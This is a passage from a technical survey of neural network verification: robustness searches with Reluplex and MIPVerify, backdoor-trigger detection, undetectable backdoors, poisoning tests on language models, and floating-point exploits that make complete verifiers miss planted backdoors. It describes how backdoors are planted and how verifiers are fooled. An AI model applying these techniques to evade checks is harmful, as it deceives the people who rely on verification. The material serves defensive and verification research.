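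If a query times out, neither number changes. This is a serious problem because the search closes in on the radius where the verdict changes, and queries tend to be hardest near that radius. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) uses a similar search to choose radii for 690 test problems, presumably to avoid trivial ones.

In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues test several radii at the same time. If one radius is safe, all smaller ones are too, and if it has a counterexample, so do all larger ones, so the solver can stop working on any radius that another result has settled. On 12 networks that classify digits, running two queries at once cut the average search from 2.7 hours to 1.9, but raised total processor time by a quarter. In 61 of 2,301 searches, timeouts and other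 failures left a wider gap than intended between the safe and unsafe radii. A solver can also save time by reusing conflicts from earlier radii, as Elsaleh and colleagues do.

Some solvers minimise the distance directly instead of testing one radius after another. Bosman and colleagues mention MarabouOpt, a version of Marabou adapted to do this.

### The 2017 experiment with Reluplex

Carlini and colleagues ran the binary search with Reluplex on an MNIST digit classifier with three hidden layers of 24 nodes, about 20,000 weights and 97% accuracy. For each of ten arbitrarily chosen test images, they looked for the closest altered image that the network would give each of the nine wrong labels. They ran these 90 searches measuring distance in the l_∞ norm and again in the l_1 norm, then repeated them all on a second version of the network that had undergone adversarial training, in which the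 developer attacks the network during training and teaches it to label the altered inputs correctly.

Every search started from an example found by the Carlini–Wagner attack. For the searches that finished, the results were:

| Network and norm | Searches finished | Attack's average distance | Smallest average distance | Average gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal training, l_∞ | 38 of 90 (42%) | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
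| Normal training, l_1 | 6 of 90 (7%) | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarial training, l_∞ | 81 of 90 (90%) | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial training, l_1 | 64 of 90 (71%) | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The last column apparently averages the gaps of the individual searches, so it differs from the gap between the two average distances. Carlini and colleagues drew no conclusion from the second row because so few searches finished.

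In the l_∞ norm, the attack's adversarial examples were on average about 12% from the optimum, which the researchers took as support for using gradient attacks in adversarial training. In many cases, though, the closest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer to the original image than the one the attack found. This happened because the attack started in the wrong direction and got stuck in a local minimum. The attack found the closest example when the researchers first moved the image slightly towards it, but random first steps did not help much.

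In the 35 l_∞ searches that finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the average smallest distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The paper reports a 423% improvement, but that figure is the ratio of the two distances, and the increase is 323%. The gain holds against every attack on these images within the l_∞ norm. A defence that only misled attacks would have left closer examples for Reluplex to find, but the average gap between the attack's distance and the smallest distance was similar on both networks, at 12.3% before adversarial training and 11.2% after it.

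The gain was not universal. In 7 of the 35 cases, adversarial training brought the closest example nearer, by 12.8% on average.

The 35 cases are also not a fair sample of the 90. On the normally trained network, the attack's average distance was 0.042 for the finished searches, which implies about 0.078 for the unfinished ones. Reluplex therefore tended to finish where the network was weakest, and these cases may have the most room for improvement. Including the unfinished searches, with the closest example known when time ran out, gives averages of 0.061 and 0.203, a ratio of 3.3. Both averages may be too high because a longer search could have found closer examples.

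Timeouts also affect the attack's measured gap. Over all 90 searches on the normal network in the l_∞ norm, the gap averaged only 6.0%, partly because Reluplex timed out in 52 of them before it could finish improving on the attack. The true average could be higher or lower than 12%.

The 90 searches are also not independent, because they cover only ten images. When the attack did badly for one wrong label, it often did badly for others on the same image. For one image of a 9, the closest adversarial examples on the adversarially trained network were 21% to 47% closer to the image than those the attack found.

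The experiment shows that adversarial training can produce real robustness and that the attack was often close to optimal on this network. It gives only a rough idea of the size of either effect, even for networks of the same size. Carlini and colleagues argue that small tests are still useful because a defence that fails on a large dataset will probably also fail on a small one, where a solver can expose the failure. Success in a small test therefore raises confidence in a defence but does not guarantee that it works at a larger scale.

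Reluplex finished far more often on the adversarially trained network, even though its searches started from more distant examples. Carlini and colleagues could not explain this. They counted the ReLUs that changed phase between the clean input and the adversarial example and found no significant difference between the networks. The cause may not show up in that count, because a solver has to consider every ReLU that could change phase anywhere in the ball.

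### Measurements on larger samples

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) formulates the search for the smallest adversarial perturbation as a single mixed-integer program, with tight bounds on every ReLU. Its verifier, MIPVerify, found smallest perturbations 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. For some networks, including one with 4,804 ReLUs, it also returned a definite result for every image in the MNIST test set, so timeouts did not skew those results.

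They compared these verdicts with projected gradient descent (PGD), a strong attack that takes many small steps within the ball. For two networks with the same design, trained for different radii, the share of test images that each method found to be misclassified was:

| ε | Without any change | After PGD | Exact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% |

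For images that the network classified correctly but that had an adversarial example within ε, PGD failed to find one about 11% of the time at ε = 0.1 and 43% at ε = 0.4. An attack can miss this many even if the examples it finds are only slightly farther away than the closest ones, because it fails whenever the closest example is just within ε and the one it finds is just outside. Tjeng and colleagues found that most misses were of this kind, and that PGD was far more likely to fail when the smallest adversarial perturbation was close to ε.

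Combining several attacks reduces the gap. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, ran six attacks and random noise on about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and kept the closest example found for each image. They compared its distance with the exact minimum from MIPVerify on nine small networks per dataset. The attacks' distances were on average 4.1% too large on MNIST and 2.2% on CIFAR-10. Marro and Lombardi also had to leave out unsolved cases, about 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10.

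The distances found by the attacks were also almost proportional to the exact ones, so Marro and Lombardi suggest estimating the smallest perturbation from attacks and correcting for how much they usually overestimate it. This would take far less computation than exact solving, but the estimate is not a certificate. The correction could fail badly on networks like those in SoundnessBench, which were trained to hide counterexamples from attacks.

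Quick methods for proving a lower bound on the smallest perturbation were much less accurate than the attacks. On the small digit classifiers that Tjeng and colleagues tested, the best such bound in the l_∞ norm was less than half the true value. Combining a quick proof with an attack may therefore give a wide range, and the true value may not be near the middle of it.

### DeepSafe: regions found from data

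All these searches require someone to choose the clean inputs. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) instead uses labelled data to find regions where the label should be constant, then checks those regions with Reluplex.

DeepSafe groups nearby inputs with k-means, a clustering method that assigns each input to the nearest of k centres and then moves each centre to the average of its group. It keeps dividing clusters until the inputs in each one share a single label. It then draws a ball around each centre, with a radius equal to the average distance of the cluster's inputs from the centre. This radius leaves out the sparse outer part of the cluster, where the true label is less certain. DeepSafe checks the densest clusters first.

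For each wrong label, Reluplex searches the ball for a point where that label scores at least as high as the cluster's label. If it finds none, the region is safe against that label, even if the network can still assign other wrong labels there. Gopinath and colleagues call this targeted robustness. In a traffic-light classifier, for example, mistaking green for red may be unacceptable, while confusing green with yellow is tolerable.

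They tested the method on one ACAS Xu network, for which they had about 2.7 million labelled inputs. DeepSafe formed 7,100 clusters with more than one input, and Reluplex had 12 hours for each of the 40 densest. It proved 18 of them safe against every wrong label and another 9 safe against some. It timed out on every label for 3 clusters and found counterexamples in 6. (These outcomes account for only 36 of the 40.)

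The network has five inputs. Its developers considered a counterexample likely to be valid only if three of them, the intruder's heading and the two speeds, had the same values as in nearby, correctly classified points. With these three inputs fixed, Reluplex found counterexamples in 4 of the 6 clusters. Experts confirmed that the counterexamples were valid, but regarded them as borderline cases of little importance.

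The 18 proofs cover only a small part of each cluster. DeepSafe formed these clusters with the l_2 norm, which Reluplex could not encode, so Reluplex searched the l_1 ball of the same radius. That ball lies inside the l_2 ball, so any counterexample it found is also in the cluster. With five inputs, however, the l_1 ball fills only about 5% of the l_2 ball's volume.

For MNIST, DeepSafe used the l_1 norm throughout. Reluplex found counterexamples for every wrong label in eight of the ten densest clusters, and for all but one wrong label in the other two.

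DeepSafe derives its regions from the data, so the user does not have to choose a radius, but it assumes that every point in a region has the same true label. If some points have a different label, a counterexample may be an input that the network classifies correctly. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, by Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, uses the term "false positive" for a counterexample that a domain expert would not consider a violation. Running the network cannot detect a false positive, so someone has to look at the input.

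### What people do with counterexamples

Exact counterexamples are useful for testing attacks. Marro and Lombardi published theirs as a dataset called UG100, so that developers of a new attack can measure how far its examples are from the optimum. Such data can also test a defence, as in the comparison of the two digit classifiers.

Developers can also add counterexamples to the training data. Spiegelman, Amir and Katz (2025), in *On Improving Deep Active Learning with Formal Verification*, did this for active learning, in which people label only the most informative images to save effort. Marabou searched for up to ten counterexamples near each newly labelled image, and each counterexample automatically received that image's label. Each new query excluded a tiny range around the last result so that Marabou wouldn't find the same counterexample again. For example, if a pixel had been 0.5,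 the next query required it to be below 0.4999 or above 0.5001.

Spiegelman and colleagues compared this with examples from the fast gradient sign method, using a score between 0 and 1 that averages test accuracy as the number of labelled images grows. Marabou's examples scored higher in all three comparisons on CIFAR-10, by 0.010 to 0.018, but in only three of six on images of digits and clothing. This is a modest gain for much more computation, and the fast gradient sign method is a weak baseline because it moves each image in only one direction. The score measures accuracy on unaltered images, so it does not show whether the networks became more robust.

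*PRUNE* (2025) points out that retraining on a counterexample may not correct the error and may create new ones. Zhou and colleagues saw something similar when they trained the SoundnessBench networks to resist attacks while keeping their planted counterexamples. Training on a new perturbation often made a network fail on earlier ones. A developer therefore needs to verify the network again after each change.

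*Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses this procedure for functions that keep a controlled system within safe limits. A verifier searches for violations, the method adds them to the training data, and training resumes from the previous weights. The loop ends when the verifier finds no violation or time runs out, so it may end without a certificate.

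*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) compares ways of repairing a controller after a verifier has found unsafe regions. One is to retrain the controller on its failures together with examples of its earlier safe behaviour, which is meant to limit unwanted changes. Among the methods that ended with a certificate, ReachECO was faster than retraining and changed the controller's behaviour less. REASSURE, which attaches a small correcting network for the unsafe region, changed the behaviour even less, but the verifier did not support the patched network's architecture and so could not certify the repair.

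## When a counterexample reveals a backdoor trigger

A counterexample to local robustness shows that some change within the ball gives one particular image a different label. A backdoor trigger is one fixed pattern that sends most images carrying it to a label the attacker chose. In a robustness query, the solver can find a new change for every image, while an attacker has to fix the trigger before knowing which image will carry it. An offending input that Reluplex or Marabou finds near a clean one therefore need not reveal the trigger, although the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) says it effectively does.

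A network with two input pixels shows the difference. A trigger could go on pixel t, and pixel c stands for the rest of the image. The network outputs B when |t − c| is at least 0.7, and A otherwise. It labels the images (0, 0) and (1, 1), written as (t, c), both as A. Changing t to 0.8 flips the first image and changing it to 0.2 flips the second, so a solver that may change t freely finds a counterexample for each. But the first image flips only if t is at least 0.7, and the second only if t is at most 0.3, so no single value of t flips both.

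Wurm distinguishes universal vulnerability, where every input has some small change that flips its label, from a universal perturbation, which is a single small change that flips the labels of most inputs.

### A white square in the corner

Attackers usually plant a trigger by poisoning the training data. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) describes an attack that Gu and colleagues introduced in 2017. The attacker stamps a small white square on some of the training images, for example 20%, and gives them all the target label. The trained network behaves normally on clean images but gives the target label to most images with the square. An attacker with access to the finished network can also plant a trigger by editing its weights.

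Stamping a 3×3 square on a black area of a digit image changes only nine of the 784 pixels, but it changes each of them by the full brightness range. This change has size 1 in the l_∞ norm, 3 in the l_2 norm and 9 in the l_1 norm, so an l_∞ certificate with radius 0.1 does not cover the stamped image.

A hand-made backdoor makes this concrete. Suppose someone adds one hidden node to an honest digit classifier:

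h = max(0, p₁ + … + p₉ − 8).

Here p₁ to p₉ are nine corner pixels, and the node feeds into the score for label 7 with weight 100. The corner is black in most digit images, so the sum is 0 and so is h. With the white square, the sum is 9, h is 1 and the score for 7 rises by 100, which is enough to beat any other label if the usual scores are much smaller than 100. When the corner is black and ε = 0.1, the nine pixels add up to at most 0.9 anywhere in the ball, so bound tightening immediately fixes the node as inactive. For these images, the correct verdict is the same as for the network without the backdoor at every radius below 8/9.

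### Patterns that certificates exclude

Robustness certificates rule out small additive triggers. If an attacker adds the same pattern to every image, and the pattern changes no pixel by more than ε, each altered image lies in the l_∞ ball of radius ε around its original. The pattern therefore cannot change the network's classification of any image that has a certificate at ε. Clipping the result to the valid brightness range doesn't affect this, because it only moves pixels back towards their original values.

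Certified accuracy therefore limits the share of images on which such a pattern can work. For the CIFAR-10 classifier with a certified accuracy of 66.0% at ε = 2/255, no additive pattern of that size can change the label of more than 34% of the test images. Low certified accuracy does not imply that a universal perturbation exists, because each image may need a different change, as in the two-pixel network.

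A user can also certify images against patches. The query for one image lets the nine patch pixels take any value from 0 to 1 and keeps the other pixels fixed. An UNSAT result for every wrong label proves that no patch at that position can change the network's label for the image. If 30% of the test images have such a proof, no trigger at that position can change the labels of more than 70% of them. The bound may be weak, though, because even a network without a backdoor can mislabel many images when the patch is chosen separately for each one.

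### One query for several images

A query for a trigger has to require the same patch to work on several images. It contains K copies of the network, one per image, and all the copies share the patch variables t₁ to t₉:

| Part of the query | Constraints |
| --- | --- |
| Patch | 0 ≤ t_j ≤ 1 for each of the nine pixels |
| Patch pixels of image k | equal to t₁, …, t₉ |
| Other pixels of image k | equal to their values in the clean image |
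| Copy k of the network | the usual linear equations and ReLUs |
| Goal for image k | the target label scores at least as high as every other label |

If the query is SAT, the solver returns a patch that works on all K images, apart from possible ties. If it is UNSAT, no patch at that position works on all K. In the two-pixel network, the joint query for images (0, 0) and (1, 1) is UNSAT, while the one for (0, 0) and (0, 0.1) is SAT, for example with t = 0.9. Every line in the table is a linear constraint or a ReLU, so Reluplex and Marabou could both handle this query in principle.

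Each added copy of the network makes the query slower to solve. A network with three hidden layers of ten ReLUs has 30 ReLUs, but five copies have 150, which gives up to 2^150 combinations of phases. With three layers of 1,024 ReLUs and 100 copies, one per image, the query has 307,200 ReLUs. In *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020) join copies of a network for a different purpose and warn that this makes the problem significantly harder to solve.

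However, the number of free inputs does not grow with K. A user can fold the fixed pixels into the biases of the first layer, which leaves nine inputs. Dividing input ranges may then work better than splitting on ReLUs.

Each query covers one position and one target label. A 3×3 patch fits into a 28×28 image in 676 positions, so checking ten target labels takes 6,760 queries for a single set of images.

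### How Pham and Sun search for a patch

Pham and Sun ran this kind of search with DeepPoly bounds and Gurobi rather than Marabou. Their method checks one patch position at a time. For each image, it uses DeepPoly to bound the label scores in terms of the nine patch pixels. If the target label's highest possible score is below another label's lowest possible score, no patch at that position can work on that image, so the method skips the remaining images and moves to the next position.

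Otherwise it combines the constraints for all K images and passes them to Gurobi. If this rules out every position, no 3×3 patch works on the whole set, and the set counts as safe for that target label.

DeepPoly uses relaxations, so a solution from Gurobi may be spurious. Pham and Sun test it by stamping the patch on the images and running the network. If the patch fails, they adjust it with a standard optimisation routine to reduce the total amount by which the target label falls short of the winning label across the K images. If this also fails, the position remains unresolved. Unlike Marabou, the method makes no case splits, so more time would not necessarily resolve the position.

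### From K images to a success rate

Real triggers fail on some images. Pham and Sun define a trigger's success rate θ as the share of images it sends to the target label when placed at some fixed position. A trigger with θ = 0.9 works on all of five randomly drawn images with probability 0.9^5, or about 59%. If such a trigger exists, at most 41% of random sets of five can be safe. So finding that clearly more than 41% are safe is evidence that no such trigger exists.

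Pham and Sun measure this evidence with the sequential probability ratio test, which draws one set of images at a time and stops once the evidence is strong enough. In their worked example, the test compares the hypothesis that about 42% of sets are safe with the hypothesis that about 40% are. Each set proved safe multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.05, and each set without a proof divides it by about 1.03. The test rules out a trigger when the ratio reaches 99, which corresponds to an error probability of about 1%.

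If every set is safe, this takes 95 sets. Pham and Sun needed 95 for target label 0 on a network with three layers of ten ReLUs. Target label 2 took 188, which implies the method failed to prove about 55 of those sets safe.

The conclusion is weaker than a solver's UNSAT result. Each set is proven safe, but the claim about the success rate has a small chance of being wrong. That claim also applies only to the images the test draws its sets from, here the 10,000 MNIST test images.

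Lower success rates are harder to rule out, and so are triggers in general when K is larger. The table gives the minimum number of sets under the settings of the worked example. It also gives the average time per target label that Pham and Sun measured on a network with five layers of 50 ReLUs, where each run had a limit of ten hours:

| Success rate θ | Images per set, K | Largest share of safe sets if a trigger exists | Fewest sets needed | Average time |
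| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 5 | 41% | 95 | 5.7 hours |
| 0.9 | 10 | 65% | 150 | 8.2 hours |
| 0.8 | 5 | 67% | 155 | 9.2 hours |
| 0.8 | 10 | 89% | 206 | 10 hours (limit) |

When K is very small, a successful search is weak evidence of a trigger. With K = 1, the search is an ordinary patch attack on one image, which often succeeds even on a network without a backdoor.

### What the experiments found

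Pham and Sun first tested 51 digit classifiers trained without a backdoor. Forty-five were small, with three to five layers of 10 to 50 nodes and ReLU, sigmoid or tanh activations. The other six were larger and included three convolutional networks. For each network and each of the ten target labels, the method searched for a 3×3 patch that would make the network give that label to the first 100 test images, excluding those that it misclassified or already gave the label. The method proved that no such patch exists for 455 of the 510 pairs of network and label, including all 60 for the larger networks. The larger networks took between six minutes and four hours each on average. The method did worst on the tanh networks, probably because its relaxation of tanh is less precise.

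The 455 proofs rule out only patches that work on every image in the set. If about 85 images remain after the exclusions, a trigger with a 95% success rate has only about a 1% chance of working on all of them, so a network with such an effective trigger could still pass.

The statistical test addresses this, but Pham and Sun had the resources to run it on only six of the small networks. With K = 5 and θ = 0.9, it ruled out triggers for all ten target labels on three networks and for nine labels on a fourth. The largest of the six had 250 hidden nodes.

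Pham and Sun then poisoned 45 new networks by stamping a white 3×3 square in a corner of 20% of the training images. The method recovered a trigger for 33 of them, in 50 seconds on average, and each was exactly the planted square. The attack had failed in the other 12. Some of these networks gave every image the target label, which left no labels for a trigger to change. In the rest, the square worked on fewer than 80% of the eligible images, and they did not run the search.

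Recovering every working trigger is a good result, but the test made the search easier than in practice. Pham and Sun kept only the images that the planted square flipped, so they knew in advance that one patch worked on the whole set. A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot select images this way. Drawing several small random sets would be a reasonable substitute, since a trigger with an 80% success rate works on every image in about a third of five-image sets.

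### Patterns that nobody planted

The method also found two triggers in one of the unpoisoned networks, which had three layers of ten tanh nodes. One patch made the network label at least 80% of the eligible test images as 2, and another did the same for the label 5. Pham and Sun suggest that the patches are related to universal perturbations, which occur in ordinary networks, and that the 80% threshold was low enough for them to count as triggers.

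A trigger that a solver finds therefore proves that the network has a weakness, but not that someone planted it. Evidence of planting has to come from elsewhere, such as stamped images in the training data. The distinction may matter little to someone deciding whether to deploy the network, because anyone who discovers an accidental trigger can use it just like a planted one.

An UNSAT verdict is also limited to the kinds of trigger in the query. Pham and Sun discuss several that need a different one:

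- If the trigger has an unknown shape, the user can search for a square large enough to contain it. A proof then covers the smaller shape too, but a large square makes a proof harder to obtain.
- If the trigger works only on one class of images, such as photographs of one person, the user has to draw the K images from that class.
- If the attacker blends a pattern into the image instead of replacing pixels, the constraints remain linear as long as the blending proportion is known.
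- If the trigger resembles a natural reflection and differs from image to image, the query needs a model of where the reflection falls, which is hard to write down.

### Marabou and backdoored networks

No published work appears to have used Reluplex or Marabou to search for an unknown trigger. The survey's claim about these solvers cites Pham and Sun, who used neither.

The closest use of Marabou is by Goldberger and colleagues, who studied watermarks in a digit classifier with 150 hidden nodes. A watermark is a secret input with an unexpected label, which lets the owner recognise a stolen copy of the network. The owner plants it with a backdoor technique, but each of the 100 watermarks was a whole image with its own label, not a pattern that works on other images. Goldberger and colleagues also knew all the watermarks from the start. They kept these inputs fixed and searched for the smallest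 change to the output layer's weights that would remove the watermarks. Wu and colleagues include this kind of modification among Marabou's applications.

Their results suggest that removing a backdoor this way can damage the network. When they minimised the sum of the absolute weight changes, removing one watermark lowered accuracy from 97% to 94% on average, and to 56% in the worst case. When they minimised the largest weight change instead, removing all 100 watermarks lowered accuracy to 5%. Removing some watermarks could also remove others. One run that targeted five removed 80, with no significant loss of accuracy.

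Most tools for finding unknown triggers don't use a solver. *DeBackdoor* (2025), for example, describes a method that starts from a family of possible triggers, stamps candidates on a few images and searches for those with the highest success rate. The method doesn't need access to the weights. As with attacks on single images, a failed search does not prove that no trigger exists.

### One level harder than robustness

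A patch that works on a sample of K images may fail on other inputs. Wurm proves that deciding whether some patch works on every input in a region is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for ReLU networks when each patch pixel can take only finitely many values, as in a digital image.

Σ₂ᵖ is one level above NP and co-NP in the polynomial hierarchy, whose levels correspond to alternations between "there is" and "for all". Certifying local robustness involves a single "for all", over the inputs in the ball. For a trigger to exist, there must be a patch such that, for all inputs carrying it, the network returns the target label. Checking a proposed patch is as hard as an ordinary certification query, and finding a trigger also requires searching over patches.

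The hardness proof turns a logical formula into a network. Some of the formula's true-or-false variables become patch pixels and the others become the rest of the image. The network counts the true clauses and returns the target label unless every clause is true. Finding a trigger therefore means finding values for the patch variables that leave at least one clause false whatever values the other variables take. For example, if the clauses are (u or v) and (u or not v) and u is the patch pixel, setting u to 0 is a trigger because one clause is false whatever v is. Setting u to 1 is not a trigger because it makes both clauses true.

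So no complete method can decide this problem with polynomially many calls to a robustness verifier unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which most theorists consider unlikely. Trying every patch would take far more calls, since nine pixels with 256 brightness levels each allow about 5 × 10^21 patches.

With K listed images, the "for all" covers only K cases, so the query can include them all. The problem therefore stays in NP, like an ordinary robustness query, and a solver such as Marabou could handle it in a single search.

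Wurm's version is stricter than a practical search for triggers because it requires a trigger to work on every input. A pattern that works on 95% of images is a serious threat, but it does not count as a trigger in the theorem. Like the hardness results for robustness, the theorem concerns only the worst case.

It is not known whether the problem is equally hard for patches whose pixels can take any real value. Wurm's proof fails there because the network evaluates both u and "not u" as false when the pixel value is 1/2. The clause (u or not u) is true for every allowed value, yet a search over real numbers would report a trigger at 1/2. Wurm suggests that this may explain why gradient-based tools, which also search over real numbers, sometimes reconstruct triggers that nobody planted. The explanation is less convincing for ordinary images because, with 256 brightness levels, a pixel can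 come within 0.002 of 1/2, so rounding the pattern would usually change little. Universal perturbations seem a more likely cause.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

An attacker can also design a backdoor to escape detection. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can get any application approved by making a tiny change to it, for instance to the last digits of the requested amount.

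The key produces a different change for each input, so this backdoor has no fixed pattern and a query with shared patch variables would miss it. Because the change is small, a robustness certificate with a large enough radius would rule out the backdoor at the certified input. In contrast, a shared-patch query can find the white square, but a small-radius certificate misses it.

Goldwasser and colleagues give two constructions. One uses digital signatures and can add a backdoor to any classifier. Someone who can run both the original and the altered classifier, but lacks the signing key, cannot feasibly find even one input on which they differ. The other works for particular training methods, including one for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer of random features. The attacker follows the training procedure on the real data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. No polynomial-time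 algorithm can then distinguish the result from an honestly trained network, even given all the weights and the training data. Both guarantees assume that certain mathematical problems are hard.

Suppose a training method always produces perfectly robust classifiers, and a backdoored version produces classifiers that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from them but that have an adversarial example near every input. A sound verifier can never certify a backdoored classifier at the relevant radius. If it could quickly certify the robust ones, running it would tell the two kinds apart. So a sound verifier that always finishes in polynomial time must almost always fail to certify the robust classifiers too.

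Reluplex and Marabou are exempt from this argument only because they have no polynomial time limit. Given enough time, a complete solver would find the adversarial example near any input of the backdoored network. In practice it would probably time out on both networks, and the user would learn nothing about which one has the backdoor.

Wurm's theorem and the result of Goldwasser and colleagues do not imply each other. Wurm's theorem concerns the hardest instances of a decision problem and needs no cryptographic assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to produce networks with backdoors that no efficient detector can find, but their result depends on cryptographic assumptions and, when the detector can read the weights, holds only for particular training methods.

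The bank could try to disable the backdoor without finding it. Further training may not help, since Goldwasser and colleagues show that their signature-based backdoors can survive it. Randomized smoothing can work if its noise is larger than the attacker's change. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can prepare a larger change, and adding enough noise to stop that may make the classifier useless on clean inputs.

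Poisoned labels alone do not give an attacker this kind of protection. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attacks in which the network learns about the trigger only from the labels of its training examples. If training on those examples teaches the network to recognise triggered inputs, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises them too. An attacker therefore cannot use poisoned labels to install a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn. The constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this limit because they tamper with the training randomness or the finished classifier.

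Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. When the rule was as hard as a standard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance level. The defender in these tests already had examples of triggered inputs, which someone auditing an unfamiliar network usually lacks.

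## Whether the verdict can be trusted

Anyone can check a SAT verdict by running the network on the counterexample. In the 2026 competition, a last-minute bug made the entrant Agate return invalid counterexamples, which the organisers' routine check rejected. An UNSAT verdict has no comparable test. It depends on every bound, case split and contradiction being correct in a search that may have taken hours, and one mistake can hide a violation. Marabou's false proofs on the transformer benchmark in 2023 went undetected until a rival team found the fault.

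An UNSAT verdict may be wrong because the solver has a bug or rounds its calculations. Even a verdict that is correct for the network as a function on real numbers can mislead a user, because the program that runs the network also rounds and may behave differently. The soundness proof for Reluplex doesn't rule out either problem, since it assumes exact arithmetic and a bug-free implementation.

### Rounding inside the solver

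Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Double precision, the usual choice for solvers, keeps about 16 decimal digits. Single precision, common for running networks, keeps about 7. The computer rounds after every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰. Working from left to right in double precision, the computer gets 0, because 2020 is too small to change the stored value of 10²⁰. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 2020.

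Most rounding errors in a solver are tiny, but the solver bases yes-or-no decisions on the rounded numbers. Suppose the true lower bound of a ReLU's input z is −10⁻⁹ and the solver computes +10⁻⁹. It then treats the ReLU as active and never checks the inactive phase. This usually matters little, because the ReLU's output is close to 0 in either phase when z is that small, but large weights in later layers can magnify the difference.

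Reluplex may need millions of pivots on a large network, and each one builds on the rounded results of earlier ones. Katz and colleagues took several precautions. Reluplex tries to avoid pivots that divide by very small numbers, and after every 5,000 pivots it measures the accumulated error as

Σ |α(x_i) − Σ c_ij α(x_j)|.

The outer sum runs over the basic variables x_i of the original tableau, and the c_ij are the coefficients in their original equations. The formula measures the difference between each variable's current value α(x_i) and the value its original equation gives. If the total exceeds 10⁻⁶, Reluplex rebuilds the current tableau from the original one. This usually takes far fewer pivots than the search has made, so less error builds up. Most experiments needed no more than two rebuilds.

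These precautions do not guarantee soundness, because rebuilding the tableau also involves rounding, and an error can affect a decision before the next check. The check covers only the current values of the variables. If Reluplex has already used a slightly wrong equation to tighten a bound, rebuilding the tableau alone does not correct that bound.

### Networks that fool a complete verifier

Zombori and colleagues showed that someone who designs a network can exploit rounding to make a verifier give a wrong result. They started with a digit classifier for which MIPVerify, the complete verifier by Tjeng and colleagues, had found that 4.38% of test images were misclassified or had an adversarial example within 0.1. They added a backdoor that changes the predicted label whenever the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05. That pixel is black in every MNIST image, so brightening it by just over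 0.05, well within the 0.1 limit, triggers the backdoor in any of them. The correct figure was therefore 100%, but MIPVerify still reported 4.38%.

The backdoor exists in exact arithmetic as well as in the running network. MIPVerify missed it because its solver added numbers in a different order and lost a small term. MIPVerify gave the wrong verdict on a simpler network built on the same principle with each of the three solvers Zombori and colleagues tried.

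Zombori and colleagues also found a defence against this backdoor attack. They change every weight at random by up to a billionth of its size. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 98.11%. The change permanently disables the backdoor in about half of cases and makes it detectable by the verifier in the rest. In one network where the backdoor still worked, MIPVerify detected it for 98.3% of the test images. They expect that other numerical attacks are possible.

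Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found false robustness claims without tampering with the network. They used adversarially trained classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 32 images from each dataset. They darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just certify it, then searched the allowed perturbations for an input that the network labeled differently when run. They ran this search with each of five standard ways of computing the convolutional layers, which round differently. Of the 320 searches, 82 found an input that disproved the verifier's claim.

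| Dataset | Cases | False claims found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 160 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 160 | 66 |

False claims were much more common when the layers were computed with Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors. It accounted for 32 of the 82 false claims but only a fifth of the cases.

Jia and Rinard deliberately chose clean inputs at the edge of what MIPVerify could certify, so these figures do not mean that a quarter of ordinary certificates are false. But an attacker who can choose the clean input can do the same. A binary search for the largest robust radius also ends close to this edge, so its last UNSAT verdict is among the most vulnerable to rounding.

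Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger ball than necessary, as a precaution against rounding error, guarantees nothing unless someone has proved a limit on that error. Without such a limit, a verifier's finding of robustness at 0.1 doesn't guarantee robustness even at 0.09999. An attacker who designs the network can also enlarge the error by scaling up the network's scores.

Looser bounds give some accidental protection against false certificates. CROWN, which needs no case splits, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened versions, so it gave no false certificates for those. Jia and Rinard could still make it produce a false certificate with a specially built network.

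### Certifying the program that runs

Even if the solver used exact arithmetic, the running program could still differ from the ideal network. Murray (2026) demonstrates this in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, using the certifier from *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, which computes in exact fractions. The certifier certifies an input if the winning score leads every rival by more than L·ε, where L limits how fast that lead can change and distances are in the l_2 norm.

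Murray first looked for any pair of inputs that would disprove a certificate on three normally trained image classifiers. The search succeeded on all three, but only at tiny radii, which depended on the precision at which the network ran:

| Precision | Radii of the false certificates |
| --- | --- |
| Half (16 bits) | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
| Single (32 bits) | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Double (64 bits) | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

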